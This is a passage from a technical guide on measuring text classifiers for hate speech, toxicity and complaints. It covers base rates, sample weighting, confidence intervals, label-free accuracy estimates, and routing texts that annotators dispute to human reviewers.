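3. Collect at least five votes on each text, from people who can't see the classifier's answer.
4. Discard nothing. Keep tied votes and texts that annotators can't make sense of, and count them.
5. Score the classifier separately at each agreement level.
6. Weight the results back to the stream if the sample contains more of some kinds of text than the stream does.
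7. Report an interval with every figure.

In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) did much of this for hate speech. They started with every tweet posted in the 24 hours from September 21, 2022, dropped retweets, and drew 20,000 at random for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three trained annotators labelled each tweet. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful.

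They ran public hate speech classifiers on these tweets and measured average precision, which summarises precision over all possible thresholds. Average precision was 9.4%, compared with 40% on existing academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck's short test cases. Part of this gap arises because a random ranking has an average precision equal to the share of hateful examples, which is lower in these tweets. The classifiers did much better than chance but were still far too inaccurate to remove tweets automatically. In no language or country could the best classifier reach 50% precision and 50% recall at the same threshold. Annotators were more likely to have disagreed about the hateful tweets it missed than about other hateful tweets.

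Five votes per text is a compromise between labeling more texts and collecting more votes on each. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that, for the same money, one rating per document ranked systems more consistently than two ratings on half as many documents. In simulations for *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), whether more items or more ratings per item worked better depended on the measure. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of raters per item for a toxicity dataset rose from 9 to 20 when the simulation modeled each rater's habits. A builder who wants only an overall score can spend the budget on more texts with one vote each, but scores by agreement level require several votes per text.

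### What the base rate does to precision

A test set with too many positive texts makes precision look too high. If the base rate is π, then:

precision = recall × π / (recall × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π))

The false-positive rate is the false alarm rate defined earlier. The table shows the formula's results for a classifier with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate.

| Share of texts that are positive | Correct flags per 10,000 texts | False alarms per 10,000 texts | Precision | F1 |
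|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2,000 | 375 | 84% | .82 |
| 11.4% | 912 | 443 | 67% | .73 |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% | .24 |

The first two rows resemble a real case. Leonardelli and colleagues counted 25.2% of the relabelled OffensEval tweets as offensive, and estimated that 11.4% of the tweets in their own pool of 400,000 were. A builder who measured this classifier's precision on a test set like OffensEval's would expect one in six flags to be wrong, but on the pool one in three would be.

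The formula assumes that recall and the false-positive rate are the same on real text as on the test set, but they may differ. On Twitter, Tonneau and colleagues found between 2.5 and 19 times as many merely offensive tweets as hateful ones, depending on the language or country. Offensive tweets are easy to mistake for hateful ones, and they made up about a third of the 50 tweets that the best classifier for each sample rated most hateful. A test set with fewer texts that are easily mistaken for hate would underestimate the false-positive rate.

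### Sampling more heavily from rare or disputed text

A random sample of 1,000 texts contains only about ten positives if the base rate is 1%. To get more, a builder can divide the stream into groups, draw extra texts from the groups that interest them, and correct for this afterwards:

weight of a text = texts in its group in the stream / texts in its group in the sample

The builder multiplies every count by these weights before calculating precision, recall or any other metric. For a proportion, such as accuracy or the base rate, this is the same as weighting each group's result by its share of the stream, as in the projection onto 400,000 tweets.

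The builder has to form the groups using something known before anyone votes, such as the classifier's score. Disagreement between classifiers is a rough guide to which texts people will dispute. In Leonardelli and colleagues' data, agreement among five classifiers correlated at 0.51 with agreement among people.

Weighting magnifies the effect of some labelling mistakes. In their data, each of the 1,925 labelled tweets that all five classifiers classified as harmless represents about 170 tweets in the pool, while each of the other labelled tweets represents about eight. People labelled 74 of the 1,925 as offensive, and those 74 account for more than a quarter of the estimated 11.4%. A few mistakes among them would noticeably change the estimate.

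Every text in the stream also needs some chance of being sampled, because weighting can't make up for texts that had no chance. Hakimi and colleagues used a language model to filter 277,902 TikTok comments down to 25,974 about immigration, and drew their test comments from the smaller pool. To check the filter, they had GPT-5.2 label 500 of the discarded comments, and it labeled none of them as mentioning immigration.

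Zero out of 500 is reassuring, but the true rate could still be up to about 0.6%, or some 1,500 of the discarded comments. GPT-5.2 labelled 5,651 comments in the smaller pool as hostile to immigrants. The filter could therefore have removed as much as a fifth of all hostile comments, even if GPT-5.2 made no mistakes. A system that used the filter would miss these comments without scoring any lower on the test comments.

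### How wide the intervals are

The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion p measured on n texts is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

This gives the nine-point margin mentioned earlier for a score of 66% on 113 disputed tweets. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 345 tweets.

This formula works badly for small samples and for proportions near 0 or 1. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, tested it in simulations and found that with fewer than 50 texts and a high score, its "95%" intervals often contained the true value less than 90% of the time. The Wilson interval is more reliable. With z = 1.96, it is:

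(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a recall of 88% measured on 30 positive texts, the usual formula gives 76% to nearly 100%, and Wilson's gives 72% to 96%.

Neither formula applies to F1, because it isn't a simple proportion. Anglin recommends adding one imaginary text to each of the four counts (correct flags, false alarms, misses and correct rejections). The builder then draws thousands of random samples of the same size from the enlarged set, with replacement, and takes the middle 95% of their F1 scores.

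The sample size for recall is the number of positive texts, and for precision it is the number of texts the classifier flags. By Anglin's figures, estimating a recall of about 80% to within five percentage points takes 245 positive texts. That means labelling about 980 random texts if a quarter are positive, 2,150 if 11.4% are, and 24,500 if 1% are. Tonneau and colleagues' sample of 20,000 tweets for Kenya contained only 31 hateful ones, so a recall estimate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

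Several texts by the same author give a less precise estimate of performance than the same number by different authors, because a classifier tends to do well or badly on all of one person's writing. The variance of the estimate grows by a factor of about 1 + ρ(B − 1), where B is the number of texts per author and ρ measures how similar the results are for texts by the same author. If ρ is 0.1, three texts per author make the confidence interval about 10% wider, and thirty make it about twice as wide.

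### An invented audit

Suppose the company that looks for complaints receives 100,000 messages in a month, and its classifier flags 6,000 of them. The company randomly draws 600 of the flagged messages and 1,880 of the other 94,000, and collects five votes on each. Each flagged message in the sample then has a weight of 10, and each unflagged one has a weight of 50. All these numbers are invented.

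| Votes | Flagged complaints | False alarms | Missed complaints | Other unflagged | Share of stream | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 270 | 30 | 4 | 1,596 | 83.0% | 90% | 93% |
| 4–1 | 120 | 40 | 12 | 168 | 10.6% | 75% | 67% |
| 3–2 | 80 | 60 | 30 | 70 | 6.4% | 57% | 35% |
| All | 470 | 130 | 46 | 1,834 | 100% | 78% | 67% |

The four columns of counts show messages in the sample, and the last three columns show results after weighting. For the whole stream, the classifier catches an estimated 470 × 10 = 4,700 complaints and misses 46 × 50 = 2,300, so recall is 4,700 / 7,000, or 67%. Without the weights, the company would have calculated recall as 470 / 516, or 91%.

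F1 is .72 for all messages and .92 for those that annotators labeled unanimously. The gap is large because annotators split 3–2 on a third of the complaints, though on only 6.4% of all messages.

The Wilson interval for precision is 75% to 81%. The interval for recall is wider, about 61% to 73%, because it depends mostly on the 46 missed complaints, each of which represents 50 messages. A purely random sample of 2,480 messages would have given margins of about seven points for both, so the extra flagged messages halved the margin for precision but hardly changed the one for recall. To narrow the margin for recall, the company could divide the unflagged messages by score and draw more of those just below the threshold, where most missed complaints are likely to be.

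The company would then report: "Precision was 78% (75% to 81%) and recall was 67% (61% to 73%) for all messages received this month. Annotators split 3–2 on 6.4% of messages, and recall on those messages was 35%." The intervals account only for random variation in which messages the company sampled. If the same five people labelled every message, results based on five other people's labels might fall outside the intervals.

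### Testing only on disputed items

A test set can also contain too much disputed text. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for checking company accounts against international accounting rules. Each item pairs a rule with a paragraph from a financial statement, and the label marks the paragraph as compliant, noncompliant or unrelated to the rule.

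Three language models labelled about 20,000 pairs of rules and paragraphs. The 11,161 pairs on which they agreed kept the models' label and were used to train a search tool that matches rules with paragraphs. The pairs on which they disagreed went to accounting analysts, and 8,837 of these became the test data for a classifier that combines the models' answers with the text of each pair. The classifier had a weighted F1 of .817 and an accuracy of 82.4%.

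Those scores apply only to the 44% of pairs that the models disputed. The classifier would probably do better on the pairs they agreed on, but nobody has checked those labels, and all three models can make the same mistake. Akasukpe and colleagues caution that .817 is not a bound on performance over the full benchmark. Overall accuracy could be anywhere from 36% to 92%, by the method used earlier for unreported items. If analysts labelled a random 400 of the agreed pairs and the classifier got 95% of them right, its estimated overall accuracy would be about 89%. Relying on a sample of 400 would add only about one point of uncertainty.

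Paragraphs that comply also make up a larger share of the disputed pairs (10.3%) than of the agreed ones (4.9%), so even a classifier that handled each class equally well in both groups would have a different weighted F1 on the full set than on the agreed pairs alone.

Disagreement among models is also a poor substitute for disagreement among people. One of the three models, GPT-4.1, answered "doesn't comply" for 95.5% of the disputed pairs and matched the human label on only 18%, so many of the disputes probably came from its bias toward that answer. When three analysts labelled 161 of the pairs, they were unanimous on 81. Most pairs outside those 161 had only one human label, so nobody can use human votes to divide the benchmark into clear and disputed items.

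### Estimating accuracy without new labels

Some methods estimate accuracy on new text from old labelled texts and new unlabelled ones. Importance weighting counts each old test text more if its kind has become more common:

weight = share of this kind of text in the new stream / share in the old test set

In the earlier example of short and long messages, this method would correctly predict the fall in accuracy to 79%. It assumes that only the mix of texts has changed, so that the same text would still get the same label.

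Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, tested that assumption on customer records from a music streaming service, where a classifier predicts who will cancel. When they simulated a real drop in customers' activity, importance weighting estimated F1 to within .01. When they simulated a fault that recorded zero activity for half the customers, the estimate was off by .16, worse than the .09 error from assuming that nothing had changed. The method had treated the affected customers as inactive, though many were still using the service. Something similar could happen with text if a software fault cut off the ends of long messages, because the method would treat them as ordinary short ones.

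Another approach estimates accuracy from the classifier's confidence. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) choose a confidence threshold so that the share of old texts above it equals the classifier's accuracy on those texts. If accuracy was 90% and 90% of the old texts had a confidence above 0.72, the threshold is 0.72. If 84% of new texts exceed 0.72, the predicted accuracy is 84%. This assumes that confidence and correctness are related in the same way on the new texts as on the old ones. The table gives the average error of such estimates, in percentage points, for a small language model on two collections of text.

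| Method | Amazon reviews | Civil Comments (toxicity) |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Importance weighting | 2.3 | 10.8 |
| Confidence threshold | 1.6 | 7.1 |

If the true accuracy is 85%, an estimate based on labelling about 300 random texts would be off by 1.6 points on average, so the threshold method saves substantial labelling work on the reviews. On the toxicity data, labelling just 16 texts would do as well as the threshold method.

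Li and Kamnitsas (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, attribute part of the problem with confidence to overconfident models, especially when classes are unequal in size. They correct the confidence for each class separately. But no correction can make these methods work for every kind of change. Garg and colleagues proved that no one can determine a classifier's accuracy from unlabelled text without some assumption about how the data changed. When only the label's meaning changes, as with the manager who counts suggestions as complaints, neither the messages nor the classifier's confidence changes. More unlabelled text doesn't help, as *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out. The same problem arises if annotators begin to disagree more about the same kinds of text.

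Ranking sources by how accurately a classifier labels them is a more modest aim. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, tried this with offensive tweets from 15 US cities and reviews of 15 types of product. Language models that predicted the classifier's mistakes ranked the sources better than measures of how much the text had changed did. The rankings were reliable mainly when accuracy differed a lot between sources and the predicted mistakes matched the real ones. A builder could use the ranking to decide which source to audit first.

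Unlabelled text is more useful alongside a few labels from the same stream. In *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) combined 20 to 100 labelled items with 1,000 unlabelled ones and the scores of several classifiers. They used patterns in those scores to estimate how likely each unlabelled item was to belong to each class. Their performance estimates had 5.1 times less error than estimates from the labels alone. The method needs labelled and unlabelled items from the same distribution, so a builder should still draw the items to label at random. It also assumes one true label per item, so it can't replace repeated votes on disputed text.

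### Reading a score from a clean test set

When a paper gives only a score on clear items, a reader can calculate the limits for accuracy on the full set from the share of items the builders removed and the cut-off they used. The share removed from each class also matters, because the builders can remove most of a rare class while removing only a small share of all items.

The next thing to find is the base rate in the test set. With it, a reader can work out the false-positive rate from the published precision and recall:

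false-positive rate = recall × (π / (1 − π)) × ((1 − precision) / precision)

If a paper reports 90% precision and 90% recall on a test set that is half positive, the false-positive rate is 10%. With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would be about 32% on a stream where 5% of texts are positive. This estimate doesn't include the effect of disputed text.

The reader should also check how the builders found the texts, whether the same authors appear in the training and test sets, and how many positives the recall figure is based on. Many papers leave out intervals. In an informal search of psychology articles that scored language models, Anglin found that fewer than half gave any measure of uncertainty. A reader who knows the number of positives can calculate an interval for recall. If the paper doesn't give the base rate or the share of texts removed, the reader can't convert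 its score into an estimate for their own stream, and will learn more by labelling a few hundred texts from it.

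## What a classifier can do with text that people dispute

In the invented audit, annotators split 3–2 on 6.4% of the company's messages, and the classifier caught only 35% of the complaints among those. The company might want to handle such messages differently, but software would first have to predict which ones people would dispute. The software could then do one of four things with them.

| Choice | What happens to the text | Main cost |
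|---|---|---|
| Force a label | The classifier gives its best guess | More wrong answers, and many people disagree even with a perfect guess |
| Add a class | The classifier labels the text "disputed" | Clear texts that end up in this class by mistake lose a useful label |
| Abstain | The classifier gives no answer | A default still applies, such as leaving a comment online |
| Refer | A person decides | Wages, delay and the reviewer's own mistakes |

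Abstaining can also distort totals. A third of the complaints in the audit were disputed, so a company that counted only the messages its classifier was sure about could greatly undercount complaints.

A less specific label sometimes avoids the problem. Muhumuza and colleagues found that 42.6% of the disagreement in HateXplain was between "hate speech" and "offensive". A site that removes both kinds of post doesn't need to settle those cases.

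### Adding a class for disputed text

Kenyon-Dean and colleagues added a class to their sentiment data by merging the tweets that had no majority label with those that a majority had called "complicated". The new class had 615 tweets, or 8.75% of the data. They then trained their logistic regression classifier to choose among positive, negative, objective and this new class.

For the new class, the classifier had a precision of .199, a recall of .138 and an F1 of .163. About 88 in every 1,000 tweets belong to the class. The classifier would flag about 61 of the 1,000, 12 of them correctly. Picking 61 tweets at random would find about five that belong to the class.

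The average F1 for the other three classes was .63, compared with .67 when the team left the disputed tweets out entirely. Some of this drop comes from the harder test, because the classifier put about 530 of the 615 disputed tweets in the other classes, where each one counts as a false alarm.

Human annotators rarely chose "complicated" either. Only 13 tweets got at least four of the five votes for it, and one got all five. Its writer described a phone as "so big and hard to use but I still like it".

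Chance also makes this class hard to learn. Suppose people are equally likely to label a tweet positive, negative or objective. Five votes can fall in 3⁵ = 243 ways, and some label gets at least three votes in 153 of them. The tweet would therefore have a majority label 63% of the time and count as an ordinary tweet. Even a classifier that flagged only evenly divided tweets would have a precision of about .37. More votes per tweet would make the class more stable.

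Leonardelli and colleagues also had poor results when they trained BERT to separate disputed tweets from clear ones, and when they added "ambiguous" as a third class beside "offensive" and "not offensive". They describe these experiments as preliminary and give no figures.

### Abstaining when confidence is low

A classifier can abstain without an extra class by labeling a text only if the probability of the most probable label is above a threshold. Raising the threshold usually lowers the error rate on the texts it labels, but it labels fewer texts. A plot of the error rate against the share of texts labeled is called a risk–coverage curve.

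Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, measured this curve for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 20,000 comments from Civil Comments. The first two columns below are from the paper, and the others are calculated from them.

| Share answered | Error rate on those | Mistakes per 10,000 comments | Mistakes avoided by the last 1,000 abstentions |
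|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.35% | 535 | – |
| 90% | 2.41% | 217 | 318 |
| 80% | 1.26% | 101 | 116 |
| 70% | 0.75% | 53 | 48 |

The 1,000 comments with the lowest confidence contain 59% of the mistakes. Suppose a site pays reviewers 10 cents a comment and they are always right. Reviewing the first 1,000 costs $100 and prevents 318 mistakes, at about 31 cents each. The second 1,000 costs about 86 cents per mistake prevented, and the third about $2.07. The site should stop reviewing when preventing another mistake would cost more than the mistake itself.

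Abstention doesn't help equally on all comments. When the classifier labeled every comment, its error rate was 20 percentage points higher on comments that mention white people than on comments that mention no identity group. When it labeled only the 70% it was most confident about, the gap was still 11 points. It made many of its mistakes on comments that mention white people with high confidence, so abstention didn't remove them. The test set had only 276 such comments, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance.

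The training method matters too. Surana also trained the classifier with Group DRO, which gives more weight to the groups with the highest error rates. That classifier's error rate rose as it abstained more, because its confidence no longer matched how often it was right.

### Reviewers disagree too

The calculation above assumed that reviewers always match the majority label. The classifier alone matched it on 682 of the 1,000 comments it was least confident about, so perfect reviewers would prevent 318 mistakes. If 70% of people share the more common view of each of these comments, a single reviewer will match it about 700 times, and referral will prevent only about 18 mistakes. If only 60% share it, the reviewer will make about 82 more mistakes than the classifier.

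If 70% of people hold a view, a vote among three reviewers would match it 78% of the time and prevent about 100 mistakes, but three reviewers cost three times as much as one. Surana doesn't report how much people disagreed about these comments, so the benefit could be anywhere between these figures and the full 318.

A trained reviewer can do better than a random annotator, especially with a written policy and the rest of the conversation to read. Review like this should help most when people dispute a text because it lacks context, but it helps less when they understand the text the same way and hold different values.

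Referral can also help find rare content. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) labelled 540,000 tweets from the same day as HateDay. Classifiers couldn't replace reviewers, but they put about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores. On average, 0.29% of tweets were hateful. Out of 100,000 tweets, reviewers who read the 3,200 with the highest scores would therefore find about 145 of the 290 hateful ones, or one in every 22 tweets they read, compared with about one in 345 if they read at random.

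The team then simulated reviewers working through tweets ranked by predicted hate and early engagement. With the moderator numbers Twitter had reported, review would prevent about 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over six languages. Preventing 80% in English would cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue, assuming wages of $20 an hour. Because people agree only moderately on what counts as hate, Tonneau and colleagues recommend training, clear guidelines and several independent reviews per tweet.

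### Does low confidence mean that people disagree?

A builder who wants people to decide disputed cases needs a way to identify those cases, which may differ from the cases the classifier is likely to get wrong. Evidence is mixed on whether a classifier's confidence can identify disputed cases.

Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, trained classifiers on majority labels from three datasets of offensive or hateful posts. Confidence was lower on disputed posts, with correlations of .37 to .45 between confidence and agreement level. "Confidence" here means the probability the classifier gave the majority label, averaged over its passes through the training data. A classifier that gives the opposite label a 95% probability therefore has a confidence of 5%, even though it isn't uncertain. A new post has no majority label, so a live system can't calculate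 this figure.

Alies, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2025), in *Measuring Label Ambiguity in Subjective Tasks using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, measured how evenly a classifier spreads its probability over the labels, which can be done on new text. They compared this with how evenly annotators' votes were spread, using data on emotions, film reviews and hate speech. They also treated the 40% of texts with the most uncertain predictions as "ambiguous" and checked how often this was wrong.

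| Method | Correlation with human disagreement | Error in detecting ambiguous texts |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 51.4% |
| One model, majority labels | .04 to .08 | 43.6% |
| Average of five models, majority labels | .07 to .22 | 41.2% |
| One model, soft labels | .29 to .38 | 37.4% |

These results are weak. Always choosing the more common answer for each dataset would give an average error of about 45%, so the five-model method is only about four points better. Two of the datasets had only about three votes per text, which makes the measure of human disagreement unreliable and lowers every correlation. Soft labels still clearly helped, and by more than they improved accuracy in the experiments on training data.

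Giving a classifier a separate output for each annotator also helps. On the Gab posts, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues defined uncertainty as the share of outputs that predict "hate" multiplied by the share that don't, which ranges from 0 to 0.25. This measure followed annotators' disagreement more closely than a single-output classifier's confidence did. It averaged 0.049 when the final label was right and 0.170 when it was wrong.

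This uncertainty still differs from disagreement between people. All the annotators of "It's OK to be a Nazi!!" called it hate speech, but only 44% of the outputs did, an uncertainty of almost 0.25. Uncertainty averaged 0.141 for missed hate speech and 0.040 for posts correctly classified as harmless, so a site could refer posts for review when the classifier labels them harmless with high uncertainty. However, a small but significant number of wrong predictions had very low uncertainty.

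General-purpose models may do worse. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) tested a cheap commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text on 142,658 comments from Civil Comments. Its confidence was no better than chance at identifying the quarter of comments that people disputed most (ROC AUC .46, where .5 is chance). The model gave "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain" a 96% probability of being toxic, but only 59% of annotators called it toxic.

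On a smaller sample of 435 comments, the same model scored .56. Two specialised toxicity classifiers, Perspective and a version of Detoxify, scored .75 and .77, but both had trained on Civil Comments, possibly including these comments. Another version of Detoxify, trained on different comments, scored .65.

### Disagreement between models

Another approach is to run several models and see whether they agree. Nakamura and colleagues gave 13 language models and three people the same political texts, and the models disagreed with each other about three times as much when the people were split. In the more reliable studies, their measure of disagreement was .075 for texts on which all three people agreed and .250 for texts on which they split, so two models chosen at random would disagree on about 8% of the first group and about 27% of the second.

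If a builder ran two of the models and sent reviewers every text on which the models disagreed, we estimate from these figures that reviewers would get about 12% of texts. People would dispute about 44% of those, more than twice the roughly 19% they disputed across all texts in these studies, but the rule would miss nearly three-quarters of all disputed texts. Running more models would help but cost more.

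Nakamura and colleagues also found that, for most models, small changes to the prompt altered the answer more often on disputed texts than on undisputed ones. A builder with only one model could therefore reword the instructions and refer texts whose label changes for review. In a separate test, 165 crowdworkers disagreed more about the texts that divided the models, so the pattern doesn't depend on the three original annotators. The team advises leaving out weak models, since their disagreements may just be mistakes.

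Older classifiers give a similar but weaker signal. The five BERT classifiers that Leonardelli and colleagues used to select tweets disagreed on about 8% of their pool. Judging by the published counts, people would split 3–2 on about a third of those tweets. Referring the tweets on which the classifiers disagreed would catch only about a fifth of those that split people 3–2, because all five classifiers agreed on most of the rest.

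Giving one model several roles is another way to get disagreement. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, prompted GPT-5.4-Nano to judge posts from five perspectives, such as preventing harm and protecting free expression. The five versions split 3–2 on 762 of 1,000 posts from a hate speech dataset, so referring every such split to reviewers would leave them with most of the posts.

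The team compared the wording of the reasons each version gave, expecting the most contested posts to be those where the versions gave similar reasons but reached different decisions. Human disagreement was highest on these 127 posts, averaging .81 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with .73 for the other 635 posts that split the versions.

The full method found the most disputed quarter of posts with a ROC AUC of .72. Using only the split in decisions gave .66, and using a single version's stated confidence gave .61. The method is less reliable for deciding which posts need no review. Posts with similar reasons and the same decision were supposed to be the safest to automate, but people disagreed more about these (.59) than about posts where different reasons led to the same decision (.34). The first group had only 41 posts, and the team didn't test the method with real moderators.

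Yadav found a cheaper signal by asking the commercial model narrower questions about each comment, such as whether it contains a threat or an insult. Comments were more likely to be disputed if several answers had probabilities near 50%. This raised the ROC AUC for finding disputed comments from .46 to .75 on the full data, but only from .56 to .61 on the smaller sample. On a hate speech dataset from another source, the ROC AUC was .52, barely better than chance. A builder would have to choose questions about what people dispute in the builder's own data.

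### Disputed texts and costly mistakes

Referring the most disputed texts doesn't necessarily prevent the most harm. Yadav treats the share of people who call a comment toxic, p, as the chance that it is toxic, and assigns a cost to each choice:

cost of leaving it up = 5 × p

cost of removing it = 1 × (1 − p)

cost of referring it = 0.5

Leaving up a toxic comment is therefore five times as bad as removing a harmless one.

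| Share who call it toxic | Leave up | Remove | Refer | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.50 | Leave up |
| 17% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 | Refer |
| 30% | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Refer |
| 50% | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Remove or refer |
| 80% | 4.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Remove |

Referral reduces loss the most on comments that about a sixth of people call toxic, and does not reduce it on comments that divide people equally. If a referral added a loss of only 0.2, evenly divided comments would be worth referring too, though referring them would still reduce loss less than referring the others. In these figures, the reviewer's decision is final and reviewers' mistakes add no loss.

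With the costs in the table, referring comments by the commercial model's confidence reduced the total cost, while referring them by its answers to the narrower questions did hardly better than referring them at random. Confidence worked partly by luck, because the model greatly overestimates toxicity. When it gives a probability of 50%, only about 24% of people would call the comment toxic, and referral happens to save the most near that point. Yadav recommends correcting the probabilities first and then referring comments by expected cost. A site that wants people to decide contested questions of value, regardless of the savings, needs to use one of the disagreement signals instead.

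### If the classifier learned only from clear text

Filtering the training set could make disputed text harder for a classifier to handle, because it removes the examples that would lead the classifier to give middling probabilities. Suppose 60% of people find a certain phrase offensive, and five random annotators label each text that contains it. If the classifier learns how often such texts are labeled "offensive", the probability it gives depends on which texts the filter keeps.

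| Training data | Probability learned for "offensive" |
|---|---|
| All texts, soft labels | 60% |
| All texts, majority labels | 68% |
| No 3–2 votes, majority labels | 79% |
| Unanimous texts only | 88% |

A system that refers texts when its confidence is below 85% would refer these texts in the first three cases but not the last. If 70% of people found the phrase offensive, a classifier trained only on unanimous texts would learn a probability of about 99%.

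Real classifiers don't learn frequencies this exactly, and none of the experiments described here compares the confidence of filtered and unfiltered classifiers on disputed text. But Alies and colleagues got better results with soft labels, which suggests that information about disagreement in the training data helps. This is another reason to keep disputed items in training if the system will abstain or refer texts.

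To test a referral rule, a builder can take a deployment sample with several votes per text and calculate the share of texts the rule refers at each level of agreement. If the rule refers 10% of unanimous texts and 10% of texts with 3–2 votes, it finds disputed texts no better than random selection would.
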